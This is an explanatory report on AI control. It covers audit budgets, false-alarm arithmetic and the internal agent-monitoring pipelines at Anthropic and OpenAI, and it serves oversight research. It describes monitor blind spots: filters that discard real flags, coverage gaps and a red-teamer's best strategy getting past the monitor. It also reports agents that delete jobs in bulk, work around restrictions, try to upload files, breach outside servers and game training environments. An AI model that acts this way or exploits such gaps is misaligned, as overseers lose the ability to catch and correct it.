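# Audit budgets and false-alarm rates as organizational choices in AI control

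## What an audit budget is and how it limits false alarms

AI control is the effort to keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if its aims are bad. It complements AI alignment, the effort to give the system good aims. *AI Control*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, traces the term to the nonprofit Redwood Research in December 2023 and compares the approach to how organizations handle employees they cannot fully trust. Such employees can still do useful work if someone limits their access and checks what they do.

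The systems at issue are mostly agents, which are AI models that run commands, edit files and call other programs on their own, often for long stretches. AI developers use them internally to write code and run experiments. In doing this work, a badly behaved agent could access sensitive systems or interfere with the training of later models.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the research organization GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), describes a way developers check this work. A *monitor*, usually another AI model, reads the *transcript* of a task, which is the record of what the agent saw, reasoned and did, and *flags* anything that looks suspicious. A person then examines the flagged item (an *audit*), judges whether anything is wrong and decides what to do. GovAI calls this offline monitoring because the check comes after the agent has acted.

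Agents produce far more than people can read. The *audit budget* is the share of actions, or the number per week, that an organization can have people audit. Researchers usually fix it at a few percent and then measure how much harm a monitor can catch within it. A company's budget instead depends on how many reviewers it employs, how long an audit takes and how much work it gives to agents. Any of these can change within a quarter.

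### From staff hours to a false-positive rate

A monitor typically gives each action or transcript a score and flags whatever reaches a *threshold*. At a given threshold, the monitor's *recall* is the share of harmful actions that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Raising the threshold tends to lower both, which means fewer false alarms but more missed harmful actions.

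Suppose that agents take N actions a week, that a share p of them is harmful, and that the monitor has false-positive rate a and recall r. There are N(1 − p) harmless actions, of which the monitor flags a share a, and Np harmful ones, of which it flags a share r. So:

flags per week = N[(1 − p)a + pr]

When harm is rare, p is close to zero, the pr term all but vanishes, and the total comes to about Na. The workload then depends almost entirely on how often the monitor is wrong about harmless actions. If the staff can do C audits a week and someone is to look at every flag, a can be no higher than about C/N. (The exact limit is (C/N − pr)/(1 − p). In the example below it differs from C/N by less than one part in a thousand.)

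In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) also describe the false-positive rate as set by review capacity, not by a target for how many flags should be real. They note that the audit budget in control research is nominally a cap on all flags (2% in one well-known setup), while their own cap covers only flags on harmless transcripts. In deployment the two caps are practically the same, because nearly every flag falls on harmless work.

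An organization can set its threshold without knowing how much harm is occurring. It runs the monitor on a batch of ordinary work that it assumes is harmless, sorts the scores, and picks the lowest threshold that flags no more than the share its audit budget allows. This does not always work, because scores come in steps, often from 1 to 10, and some monitors give the top score to many harmless transcripts. Any threshold that flags anything then exceeds the budget. Pramod and colleagues tested one monitor whose lowest achievable false-alarm rate on one class of cases was 63%, against a budget of 10%. A company with such a monitor would have to replace it, add a further check after it, or leave flags unread.

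### A million actions a week

The same calculation applies to security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's computers for intruders. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) models these teams' staff time as the number of events, times the share that needs a person, times the hours each of those events takes.

If agents take 1,000,000 actions a week and the monitor has a false-positive rate of 1%, it raises about 10,000 flags. At ten minutes per audit, reviewing them all takes about 1,667 hours, which is full-time work for about 42 people on 40-hour weeks. A 2% rate would need about 83 people, and a 10% rate more than 400. A team of five can do 1,200 audits a week, so its monitor may flag no more than about 0.12% of harmless actions.

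The ten minutes is an average, and some flags may take much longer, so it makes sense that Casoria and colleagues count the hours separately for each level of severity. If one flag in a hundred takes five hours to investigate, the 100 slow flags add nearly 500 hours of work, which requires roughly twelve more reviewers.

If the agents' work doubles while the staff stays at 42, the staff can still do 10,000 audits, but now out of 2,000,000 actions. The highest false-positive rate they can handle therefore falls from 1% to 0.5%, even though the monitor and the reviewers are as good as before. The organization has to either raise the threshold, which probably loses some recall, or leave half the flags unread. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) describes the same constraint in software teams, where requiring a person to read every line caps the agents' output at the reviewers' capacity.

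### What the reviewers find

*Precision* is the share of flags that are real problems. Suppose that 10 of the million actions are harmful and the monitor's recall is 80%. The monitor flags 8 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless actions, so its precision is 8 in about 10,008, or 0.08%. If 42 reviewers split the flags, each reviews about 238 per week and sees a real problem about once every five weeks.

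With the same error rates, this monitor would have a precision of about 99% on a test set in which half the items were harmful. Ignoring the proportion of harmful items is called the base-rate fallacy, and Stefan Axelsson warned of it in intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) returned to his argument and found that most machine-learning detectors still raised a false alarm on about one in a hundred harmless events, with rare exceptions at one in a thousand. For the million actions, a rate of one in a thousand would mean 1,000 false flags and a precision of 0.8%. For half of the flags to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about eight harmless actions in a million while keeping its 80% recall.

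*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends that researchers discuss false positives in relation to how common harmless events are, so that readers can see the workload. A 1% false-positive rate, for example, must be multiplied by the number of harmless events to give the number of false alarms.

Auditing can be worthwhile even when precision is low. In the example, reviewers perform about 1,250 audits per catch, which takes 208 hours. Whether that is too much depends on the harm prevented, and it is a small effort if the harmful action would have corrupted the training of the company's next model. However, the formula does not account for the effect of false alarms on reviewers' attention. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, traces alert fatigue to the tension between detection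 rules that miss little and analysts' limited capacity. A reviewer who has opened a thousand harmless flags in a row is unlikely to read the next one as carefully as the first.

### Losses along the pipeline

The usual remedy is a *second-stage filter*, an automated step that discards or ranks flags before a person sees them. Suppose a filter discards 95% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the real ones. The 10,000 false flags shrink to 500, and reviewing them takes just over two people instead of 42. The limit C/N now applies to the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags and the filter keeps, so a company can run its monitor at a much lower threshold than it could with reviewers alone.

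The filter also lowers recall. Of the 8 harmful actions flagged, it passes on 7.2 on average. If the reviewers then recognize 70% of the real problems they see, they notice about 5 of the original 10 harmful actions. Overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage, so 80% × 90% × 70% gives about 50%, even though no single stage misses more than 30% of the harmful actions that reach it.

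Lawyers who search for documents in litigation had this problem long before AI developers did. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) describe a keyword search with 70% recall, followed by a software classifier with 80% and then human readers with 75%, which together find 42% of the relevant documents. They complain that vendors and commentators count only the classifier's recall and ignore the documents lost in the steps before and after it.

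The multiplication is exact only if testers measure each stage on the harmful items that reach it. If they measure every stage separately on one common set of cases, the product can be too high or too low. The pipeline loses fewer harmful items than the product suggests when its stages tend to miss the same ones, because items that a later stage would have missed never reach it, and it can lose more when the stages miss different ones. Either way, the pipeline cannot catch more than its weakest stage does.

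AI developers test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. GovAI found that Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flagged these transcripts, but not what share got through the later filters to a human reviewer. GovAI wants companies to report that share, and also the share of those transcripts that reviewers then escalate.

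To test the human review stage, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes inserting known-bad outputs into the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch under their normal load. Testing a rested reviewer with an empty queue would be much less informative.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people review a sample of unflagged cases to estimate how many faults the monitor missed. This works for common faults, but when the base rate is low, a random sample will probably miss them. In the example, a reviewer who drew 1,000 unflagged actions at random would have about a 0.2% chance of including either of the two harmful actions that the monitor missed. Developers can measure recall on synthetic attacks instead, but the result is informative only if those attacks resemble real ones. A developer with few or no real attacks for comparison can't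 measure that resemblance and has to argue for it.

### Which share of what

Companies, researchers and regulators all speak of the percentage of AI activity under review, and they often divide different things by different things. With the filter in place, and with a monitor that sees everything, the million actions give these figures:

| Measure | What it divides | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
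| Coverage | Actions that a monitor scores, by all actions | 100% |
| Flag rate | Flags, by actions scored | 1% |
| Share of flags read | Audits, by flags | 5% |
| Audited share | Audits, by all actions | 0.05% |
| Precision after the filter | Real problems, by audits | 1.4% |

A company in this position could truthfully say that it monitors all of its agents' actions, that people read one flag in twenty, or that people read one action in two thousand. In practice, the share that people read can be much smaller. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) combines Anthropic's published figures to show that monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week, and that people read about 50 of those. That is 0.05% of the flags and at most about 0.0001% of the transcripts.

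*Coverage*, the share of AI activity that any monitor sees, works like one more stage in the pipeline. If the monitor saw only half of the actions, and harm were spread evenly, the pipeline that catches about half would catch about a quarter. But harm may not be spread evenly, and an organization may know least about the activity it doesn't monitor. Organizations also report coverage in different units. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated it as a minimum share of code edits and commands for most of its employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI puts the unmonitored share of its traffic at under 0.1%.

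A false-positive rate per action differs from a rate per transcript, because one transcript can hold a hundred actions. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one action in about 63% of harmless hundred-action transcripts. Real mistakes cluster, since whatever confused the monitor once will probably confuse it again a few steps later. The true share is therefore likely to be lower, though it could still be many times 1%. Auditing a whole transcript also takes longer than checking one command, so a budget of 2% of transcripts and a budget of 2% of actions may require very different numbers of staff.

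### What the organization decides

The people who run the monitoring have little control over p. The other quantities in the formula follow from decisions about coverage, the threshold, filters, headcount, hours of duty and the response to a confirmed problem.

Coverage and filters use computing power, and CSET observes that companies racing one another find any added cost to research hard to justify. Automation doesn't reliably pay for itself either. When Casoria and colleagues simulated language models taking over part of the analysts' work in security centers, most configurations lost money. The result depended most on how far the model could work without a person checking it, and that independence helped only if the model was accurate enough to trust.

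A company can start another thousand agents in an afternoon, but it takes time to find and train a reviewer who can tell sabotage from an odd but harmless command. Reviewers may also leave soon after training, since Casoria and colleagues cite figures showing that 70% of security industry analysts with under five years' experience leave within three years. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends that an organization set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds that limit, the organization must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones, or add reviewers. This keeps the volume of AI work within what the audit budget can cover. Without such a rule, an organization that adds agents has to lower the false-positive rate or let unreviewed flags accumulate.

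A weekly audit budget doesn't show when reviewers are on duty. Forty-two reviewers working office hours cover only 40 of the week's 168 hours, so if the agents run at a steady pace around the clock, about three-quarters of flags arrive when nobody is at work. A flag raised at 5 p.m. on Friday waits 64 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes more than four full-time people, before allowing for holidays and illness. GovAI asks companies to report the time between an attack and its detection, and a company could have enough reviewer hours for each week's flags and still do badly on that measure.

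A reviewer who finds something has to be able to act on it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that the person named as accountable must have the power to reject the work, demand evidence, narrow the agent's task or let the agent resume, and that naming someone without those powers "assigns accountability without control." Investigating flags also takes time from the same staff who do the audits, so a reviewer who spends a week on one real flag leaves 240 others unread.

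## Anthropic's internal monitoring: thousands of flags and a few dozen transcripts read each week

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, monitors the agents its staff use for coding and research. It published figures on this monitoring in February, April and August 2026. Over those months the agents took on longer tasks and the monitors improved. The number of transcripts people read each week rose from about 20 to about 50 and then stayed there.

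### February: 10,000 flags and 20 transcripts

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the monitoring pipeline as it stood in February, when it centered on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. For more than 90% of employees, a monitor running on Claude Opus 4.5 checked at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands. A fairly small minority had opted out, some because they worked with user data that the monitor could not yet handle with enough privacy. Some other internal uses of AI had no such monitor.

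The 10% understates how much the monitor read, because each check covered the whole transcript up to that point as well as the latest action. If each action had an independent 10% chance of being checked, the chance of at least one check in a transcript of 20 actions would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

The monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, filtered out the common kinds of false alarm, then summarized the remaining transcripts in several rounds. An AI control researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

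Twenty out of 10,000 flags is 0.2%. At ten minutes each, reading every flag would have taken about 42 full-time reviewers, as in the earlier example, while reading 20 takes less than three and a half hours. Even if a full transcript takes an hour, reading 20 takes half of one person's week. The summaries gave the researcher some view of other flags, but how good a view depends on what the summarizing model left out.

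Anthropic had tested the monitor only in what it called an early pilot. The monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic transcripts that contained subtle attacks. It caught all 37 in a simpler set from the UK's AI Security Institute and 98% of 46 from another group of outside researchers. It also caught all five real transcripts that staff had edited by hand to include an attack. But the company had not tested the filter, or the pipeline from end to end, so these results give only an upper limit on overall recall.

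The volume of flags was already a problem by then. Staff were using Claude Code more, which produced more flagged transcripts, so Anthropic updated its analysis tools to handle the load. Hiring enough people to keep reading the same share of flagged transcripts would have been far more expensive, and it is hard to see what a company would gain from having 42 people read mostly harmless transcripts. But relying on software meant that more of the pipeline's recall now depended on automated steps that nobody had tested.

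### April: a better monitor and three times the flags

By April staff were using a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, often for tasks that ran for hours or a day. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes two monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6. One read only the agent's output, including its written reasoning. The other also read the prompt, which contained the instructions and earlier material the agent was responding to. The monitors sampled between 0.02% and 100% of outputs, depending on the kind of traffic. They sampled the most common coding agents most heavily, and the second monitor covered most of those agents' prompts.

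The output-only monitor flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it checked. The second monitor flagged 0.3% at first, then 1% after Anthropic switched to a version that wrote out its own reasoning before giving a verdict.

That switch raised recall on most of the company's test sets. Recall rose from 92% to 100% on synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behavior, and from 70% to 93% on 69 transcripts in which Mythos Preview had completed a hidden harmful task. But on seven real transcripts of reckless or insecure behavior, the new version caught five, one fewer than the old version.

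The new version also produced more than three times as many flags from the same traffic. If people read the same number of transcripts as before, each flag's chance of being read falls by about two-thirds. The change may still be worthwhile, because a harmful action can't reach a reader through this pipeline unless a monitor flags it. But the later steps must also keep the additional harmful actions that the new version catches, or people still won't see them.

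For the second monitor, a filter removed 95% of the flags, and a summarizing tool then gave a researcher about 30 summaries a week. If the monitor had raised 10,000 flags in a week, as February's monitor did, the filter would have left 500, and the summarizing tool would have had to drop 94% of those to get down to 30. Across the whole pipeline, researchers read about 50 transcripts a week and escalated some of them.

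The April flag rates don't come with a weekly total. Pistillo and colleagues calculated the share of flags read as 0.05%, which would be a quarter of February's share. This comparison is rough. Their calculation assumes a lower flag rate than any of the April rates, so the units probably differ.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the document that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs and clearly dishonest behavior in fewer than 0.0002%. If monitors flag about 1% of outputs, at most one flag in 100 involves an attempt to get around restrictions, and at most one in 5,000 involves clear dishonesty. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen flags a week would see a case of clear dishonesty at most about once every two years.

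The readers use a ranking to choose transcripts. According to Anthropic, the pipeline surfaced several of the most important dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took in internal use, along with several instances of dishonesty that nobody had noticed by other means. This is the best evidence that reading 50 transcripts a week can be worthwhile. It shows that the filter and summaries push some real problems to the top, but not what share of them.

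### August: wider coverage, the same reading

Anthropic's third report appeared in August and covered events up to mid-July. A security blogger's account of it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives sampling rates again ranging from full coverage down to 0.02%. About half of the coding agents' text passed at some point through the prompt-reading monitor, which now ran on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. The pipeline still surfaced about 50 transcripts a week for manual review.

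| | Share of activity sampled | Models running the monitors | Transcripts read per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | At least 10% of code edits and commands, for over 90% of employees | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 20 |
| April | From 100% down to 0.02%, depending on the traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 50 |
| August | From 100% down to 0.02%, depending on the traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 | About 50 |

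At the end of August, Anthropic extended offline monitoring again, to most other internal use of its frontier agents (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It announced no matching increase in human reading. Wider coverage is still useful because a monitor can only catch problems in the activity it covers. But it also produces more flags, and at 50 transcripts a week, people will read an even smaller share of them unless the filter gets stricter.

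### Changing the filter without measuring recall

The filter and the summaries discard almost everything between the monitor and the reader. Anthropic ran one simple test of this step in April. Staff inserted five transcripts into a day of real traffic. The transcripts came from an internal exercise in which people had played a misbehaving agent, and the second stage surfaced four of them. The test measured something close to what GovAI wants developers to report, the share of planted transcripts that get through the filters to a reader.

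Five transcripts are too few to estimate precisely what share of real problems the filter keeps. A filter that kept 70% of them would surface at least four out of five in about 53% of such tests, and one that kept only half would do so in about 19%. With 100 planted transcripts and a result of 80%, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. The test also covered only the flags from the prompt-reading monitor. Anthropic did not run a similar test on the second stage behind the output-only monitor.

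The company also updated the filters regularly without evaluating the effect on recall. When the monitor keeps flagging some harmless routine, the person reading the results may add a rule to exclude it, which improves the queue at once. If the rule also excludes a few real problems, nobody notices. The researchers read about 50 transcripts both before and after the change, so the output of a filter that has lost a third of its recall can look much like that of a good one.

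Reading a sample of the discarded flags would help a little. If Anthropic spent ten of its 50 weekly readings on flags that the filter had thrown out, it would read 520 of them in a year. If none was serious, it could say with 95% confidence that less than about 0.6% of the discarded flags were serious problems. But the filter discards 95% of the roughly 100,000 weekly flags that Pistillo and colleagues estimated, so there could still be more than 500 missed problems every week. Planted transcripts give a much more precise answer for the same reading time, provided they resemble real attacks, and staff could rerun the same set whenever someone changes a filter.

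### Two deletions that never reached a reader

Mythos Preview twice deleted jobs in bulk from the shared computing clusters where Anthropic's researchers run experiments, inadvertently in the company's view. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the pipeline did not surface them. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage gives most weight to actions that could lead to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or planting a hidden weakness in code. The company still considers the deletions clear violations of what the users wanted and says it would have liked the pipeline to surface them.

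The monitor flagged both of these events, but the second-stage filter discarded both flags because it ranked the harm low, so the monitor's recall was 100% and the pipeline's was zero. The 95% of flags that the filter discards are therefore a mixture of harmless actions and real but lower-ranked problems, in unknown proportions. Counting them all as false positives would underrate the monitor and overrate the filter.

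There is a reasonable case for ranking transcripts this way when staff can read only 50. Researchers tend to notice when their jobs are deleted. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes another case in which agents outside the monitoring deleted a large number of jobs, and the deletion itself alerted staff. Quiet sabotage gives no such signal, so reading transcripts is more useful for catching it. But a model that accidentally deletes other people's work is reckless in a way that developers want to know about early, and a filter designed to find catastrophic behavior will keep screening it out. A company with a larger audit budget would have to choose between the two less often.

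### Which findings staff investigate

Under Anthropic's April procedure, staff who found a strange transcript reported it on the company's internal Slack, then weighed various factors to decide how much effort to spend explaining it. Anthropic was more likely to put a well-staffed team on a major problem, such as models gaming the tests that score them, and less likely to investigate rarer failures with no clear path to a major incident. The February policy was nearly the same.

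This makes sense for ordinary software faults, where the common ones do the most damage. Deliberate sabotage, if it ever happened, would probably be rare, and a careful saboteur would leave no obvious link between the action and the harm. Anthropic expects its investigations to catch blatant misbehavior but says they may not reliably catch subtler forms without unambiguous evidence. It had not evaluated how well the investigations work, so the last step in the pipeline also has no recall figure.

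Another part of the company provides better evidence about how well human judgment copes with a heavy workload. AI models learn partly by attempting tasks in training environments that score them automatically. If an environment has a flaw, a model can learn to cheat for a high score, so Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag possible flaws and people to decide whether each flag is right. Anthropic later reported that by spring 2026 its teams were producing environments faster than this system could vet them, and flaws were accumulating faster than staff could filter or fix them.

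The company responded in April by freezing all changes to its production training environments for about a month, rebuilding the review process and requiring every repaired environment to pass certification again. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends stopping the inflow of work when it exceeds what reviewers can handle.

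Reviewers had also dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training too long. Anthropic said it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. These mistakes happened where real problems were common, perhaps one environment in ten. Real problems are far rarer in agent transcripts, which should make alert fatigue worse. But a researcher who reads a few dozen well-chosen transcripts a week is probably less tired than someone clearing a backlog, so the error rate could be lower. Neither the February nor the April report includes an error rate for transcript review.

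### Anthropic's case that this is enough

Anthropic argued in February that its readers don't need to catch every harmful action, because detecting just a handful of clear sabotage attempts could lead the company to withdraw the model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. A model pursuing a harmful plan would therefore have to avoid obvious slips repeatedly, and Anthropic thought Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was unlikely to manage that.

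Monitoring had only a supporting role in this argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims, reviewed the same case in a separate Anthropic sabotage report. As METR (2026) explains, Anthropic listed eight pathways by which sabotage might lead to disaster and estimated how much each mitigating factor helped. It rated monitoring and related safeguards as a moderate help against five pathways and a weak help against three. Anthropic relied more on evidence that the model had no lasting harmful goals and lacked the skill to hide such goals.

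In April the company added a calculation for a model that has n good opportunities to attack and takes each one independently with probability p. The chance that it attacks exactly once is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is highest when p = 1/n and is then about 37% for large n. Even a model that had tuned its behavior perfectly to attack once would therefore have about a 63% chance of never attacking or attacking at least twice. Anthropic concludes from this, and from the difficulty of such tuning, that a model that attacked once would probably attack again and give the monitors another chance to detect it.

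That conclusion doesn't quite follow. The 63% consists of a 37% chance of no attack and a 26% chance of two or more. Among models that attack at least once, about 58% would do so only once. With a lower p, the proportion is even higher. A model that averages 0.1 attacks and has made at least one will have made only one about 95% of the time. Among models that attack, repeated attacks are more likely than a single one only when the average is above roughly 1.3. The calculation does show that a single attack is less likely than not overall, which is reassuring, but it is less helpful for a model that misbehaves very rarely.

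Repeated attacks also improve the odds of detection only if the monitors' misses are independent. If a pipeline caught half of all attacks at random, it would catch at least one of five attacks about 97% of the time. But the two job deletions were similar, and the second stage probably dropped both for the same reason. The pipeline could likewise miss all five attacks if they were of a kind that the filter ranks low.

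Anthropic excludes sandbagging (deliberately poor work) from its conclusion and claims a significant layer of defense only against damage that it can undo. It also says that its safeguards rely significantly on the model not knowing their weaknesses. The monitoring coverage had gaps that an AI could in principle predict, but the company thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit them competently, so it treated them as a fixed loss of recall.

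Anthropic also has checks outside the pipeline. People review code before it enters the main shared codebases, and users approve some commands as the agent works, though Anthropic regards that approval as weak. Staff also know the model's usual mistakes and have good reason to check its output before relying on it. These checks could catch things that the filter drops, but they depend on how closely busy people look at work that is usually fine.

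In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", while acknowledging that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Its case still included a similar argument about repeated attempts, which did not convince thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document. thezvi objects that the warning signs of serious misalignment might look no different from the misbehavior that the company already sees and tolerates. If so, someone could read the decisive transcript and mistake it for ordinary misbehavior. thezvi also points out that Anthropic did not notice unintended internet access in its evaluations until events at another developer prompted a search. Anthropic missed it because its offline monitoring left out most evaluations.

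### METR's tests and reviews

Besides reviewing the argument, METR had a staff member spend three weeks in February and March trying to get past Anthropic's offline monitoring. The staff member found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since fixed some of them and says none was as severe as those it already knew about. In the April results, the earlier version of the prompt-reading monitor largely held up against five of ten moderate-effort attack strategies, and the later version against about seven and a half. Both versions caught almost none of the attacks using the best strategy.

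The monitor's recall depends heavily on who is attacking. The version that flagged every synthetic transcript in one test set also held up against most of a skilled tester's strategies, but not against the best one. Anthropic argues that present models would not find such weaknesses or reliably use them. Adding human readers would do little to catch attacks that use the best strategy, because the monitor hardly ever flags those attacks. The money would be better spent on improving the monitor or on having more people try to break it.

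METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 and March 3 versions of the sabotage report. It recommended that readers use its review of the first version, which covers the report as METR originally received it. External review of the August report was slower to start. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request one, but thezvi noted at the time that it had not done so.

METR also looked at internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected that to change substantially within months. Anthropic had reached a similar view of its own processes by April, when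 it reported errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security and called that standard of rigor insufficient for more capable models.

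## OpenAI's internal monitoring: near-total automated coverage and few human reviews

OpenAI has an AI model read almost everything its internal coding agents do, whereas Anthropic checks only a small sample of some of its traffic. Even so, about the same number of transcripts reached people at each company in early 2026.

### March: tens of millions of transcripts and about 1,000 alerts

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The other 0.1% came mostly from custom or local setups. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time, and read everything a coding agent had seen and done, including the agent's written reasoning. Higher-severity cases went to people within 30 minutes. The monitor had caught agents working around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet, but no sabotage.

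By then the system had run for five months and read tens of millions of transcripts, according to IT Brief UK. No real transcript reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserved for rare and serious signs such as a coherent hidden plan. About 1,000 reached the moderate level and went to members of two safety and security teams. Many of those came from OpenAI staff who had provoked the agents to test the system.

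"Tens of millions" could mean anything from about 10 million to just under 100 million, so between 0.001% and 0.01% of transcripts reached people. The 1,000 alerts over five months average about 46 a week, close to the roughly 50 a week that Anthropic's researchers were reading by April. Auditing 46 alerts would take one person less than eight hours a week at ten minutes each, or slightly more than a full-time week at an hour each.

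The two companies arrive at these similar numbers differently. Anthropic's figure seems to work like a quota, since it stayed at about 50 while coverage and the agents' workload changed. OpenAI's reviewers receive everything the monitor rates as moderate or worse, so the number of alerts should rise when agents misbehave more. This makes OpenAI's number more informative, provided that enough reviewers are free to handle the increase.

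It also means that the severity rating acts as a second filter. If OpenAI's monitor had flagged 1% of transcripts as odd, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's monitors flagged outputs in April, it would have produced between 100,000 and a million flags. The cutoff at moderate severity would then have removed at least 99% of them before human review.

OpenAI's one check on what the monitor missed was to compare its flags with cases that employees reported through other channels. The monitor had flagged all of those cases, as well as some that nobody had reported. If employees had reported 30 cases, flagging all of them would imply a recall of at least 90%, with 95% confidence, but only for misbehavior that a busy employee notices. Employees and the monitor could both miss subtler misbehavior.

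The zero at the highest severity level is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the monitor catches every such case, a count of zero is consistent with an underlying average of up to about three cases in five months. That limit rises to six if the monitor catches half of the cases, and to 30 if it catches one in ten. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehavior and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

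### October: cheap checks first

After its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, OpenAI expanded its monitoring system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described the new version on October 29. The system covers all internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that it also covers every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. By November 18, monitoring covered all internal deployments in which models use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

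METR and Redwood Research tested the older version in July and August and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. That is about a hundred times the gap OpenAI reported in March, though for a different period. If harm were spread evenly across the traffic, this gap would limit the whole pipeline's recall to 90%, however good the later stages were. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they found and is still working on one.

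Having a strong model read all of this traffic closely would be expensive. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, describes a four-layer system that uses little computing power in the first layer and more in each later one.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns as it works. The model computes that activity anyway, so a probe should add little computation. OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms. A false alarm at this stage requires more computation by another model but no human time, so the threshold can be far lower than if people had to read every flag. The probes save computing power at the next layer.

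OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. It therefore also passes on a random 5% of the traffic that they don't flag. If the probes flag a share f of the traffic, the next layer reads f + 0.05(1 − f). For three possible values of f, that gives:

| Share the probes flag | Share the next layer reads | Part of that reading due to the random sample |
|---|---|---|
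| 1% | 5.95% | 83% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 30% | 33.5% | 10% |

The sample adds little to the next layer's workload when probes flag a lot of traffic, but makes up most of that workload when they flag very little. In all three cases, the next layer reads about a third of the traffic or less.

A model can also read a far larger sample than a person. In the earlier example of a million actions a week, a reviewer's sample of 1,000 had almost no chance of including either of the two harmful actions the monitor missed. A 5% sample contains about 50,000 actions and has nearly a 10% chance of including at least one of them. If the probes kept missing two a week, the chance of having sampled at least one would pass 50% after seven weeks and reach 99.5% after a year. Random sampling is therefore likely to reveal a recurring blind spot in the probes over time, but unlikely to stop any particular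 attack.

Sampling 5% of the unflagged traffic also gives an estimate of what the probes miss, because each problem found stands for about 20 in that traffic. Finding three would suggest about 60 in total, with a 95% range of roughly 12 to 175. But the estimate includes only problems that the next layer recognizes. If the model there misses the same problems as the probes, even a much larger sample won't reveal them.

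Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the next layer. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes," which might mean either that the probes would flag so much of this traffic that they would save no work, or that OpenAI doesn't want to rely on them where a miss would be most serious. Either way, the company pays for a fuller reading of this traffic.

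### From the model reviewer to the network logs

Layer 1 is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had. It looks for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. This layer probably accounts for much of the computing cost, since it has to read all the traffic that skips the probes, and its cost grows with the agents' output. OpenAI is moving toward checking that traffic at least every 30 minutes, which would limit how long an agent could misbehave before a check. With layer 1 in place, the slower investigators in layer 2 don't have to open every transcript.

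Layer 2 is an investigating agent. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, look up what an evaluation was for, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment. Each investigation costs much more than a layer 1 reading, but there are far fewer of them. This layer saves human analysts time on the slow part of an audit. In the earlier example, the few flags that were slow to audit added nearly 500 hours of work a week, and much of that would be the kind of reconstruction that OpenAI now gives to a model.

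This investigator has two versions. The security version looks for incidents that may need someone to step in, such as an agent that has escaped its test environment, while the alignment version looks for behavior worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. Anthropic's pipeline handled this distinction poorly when it dropped the two bulk job deletions. With two investigators, reckless but minor behavior doesn't compete with possible sabotage for the same few places in a queue, though people still need time to read the alignment investigator's reports.

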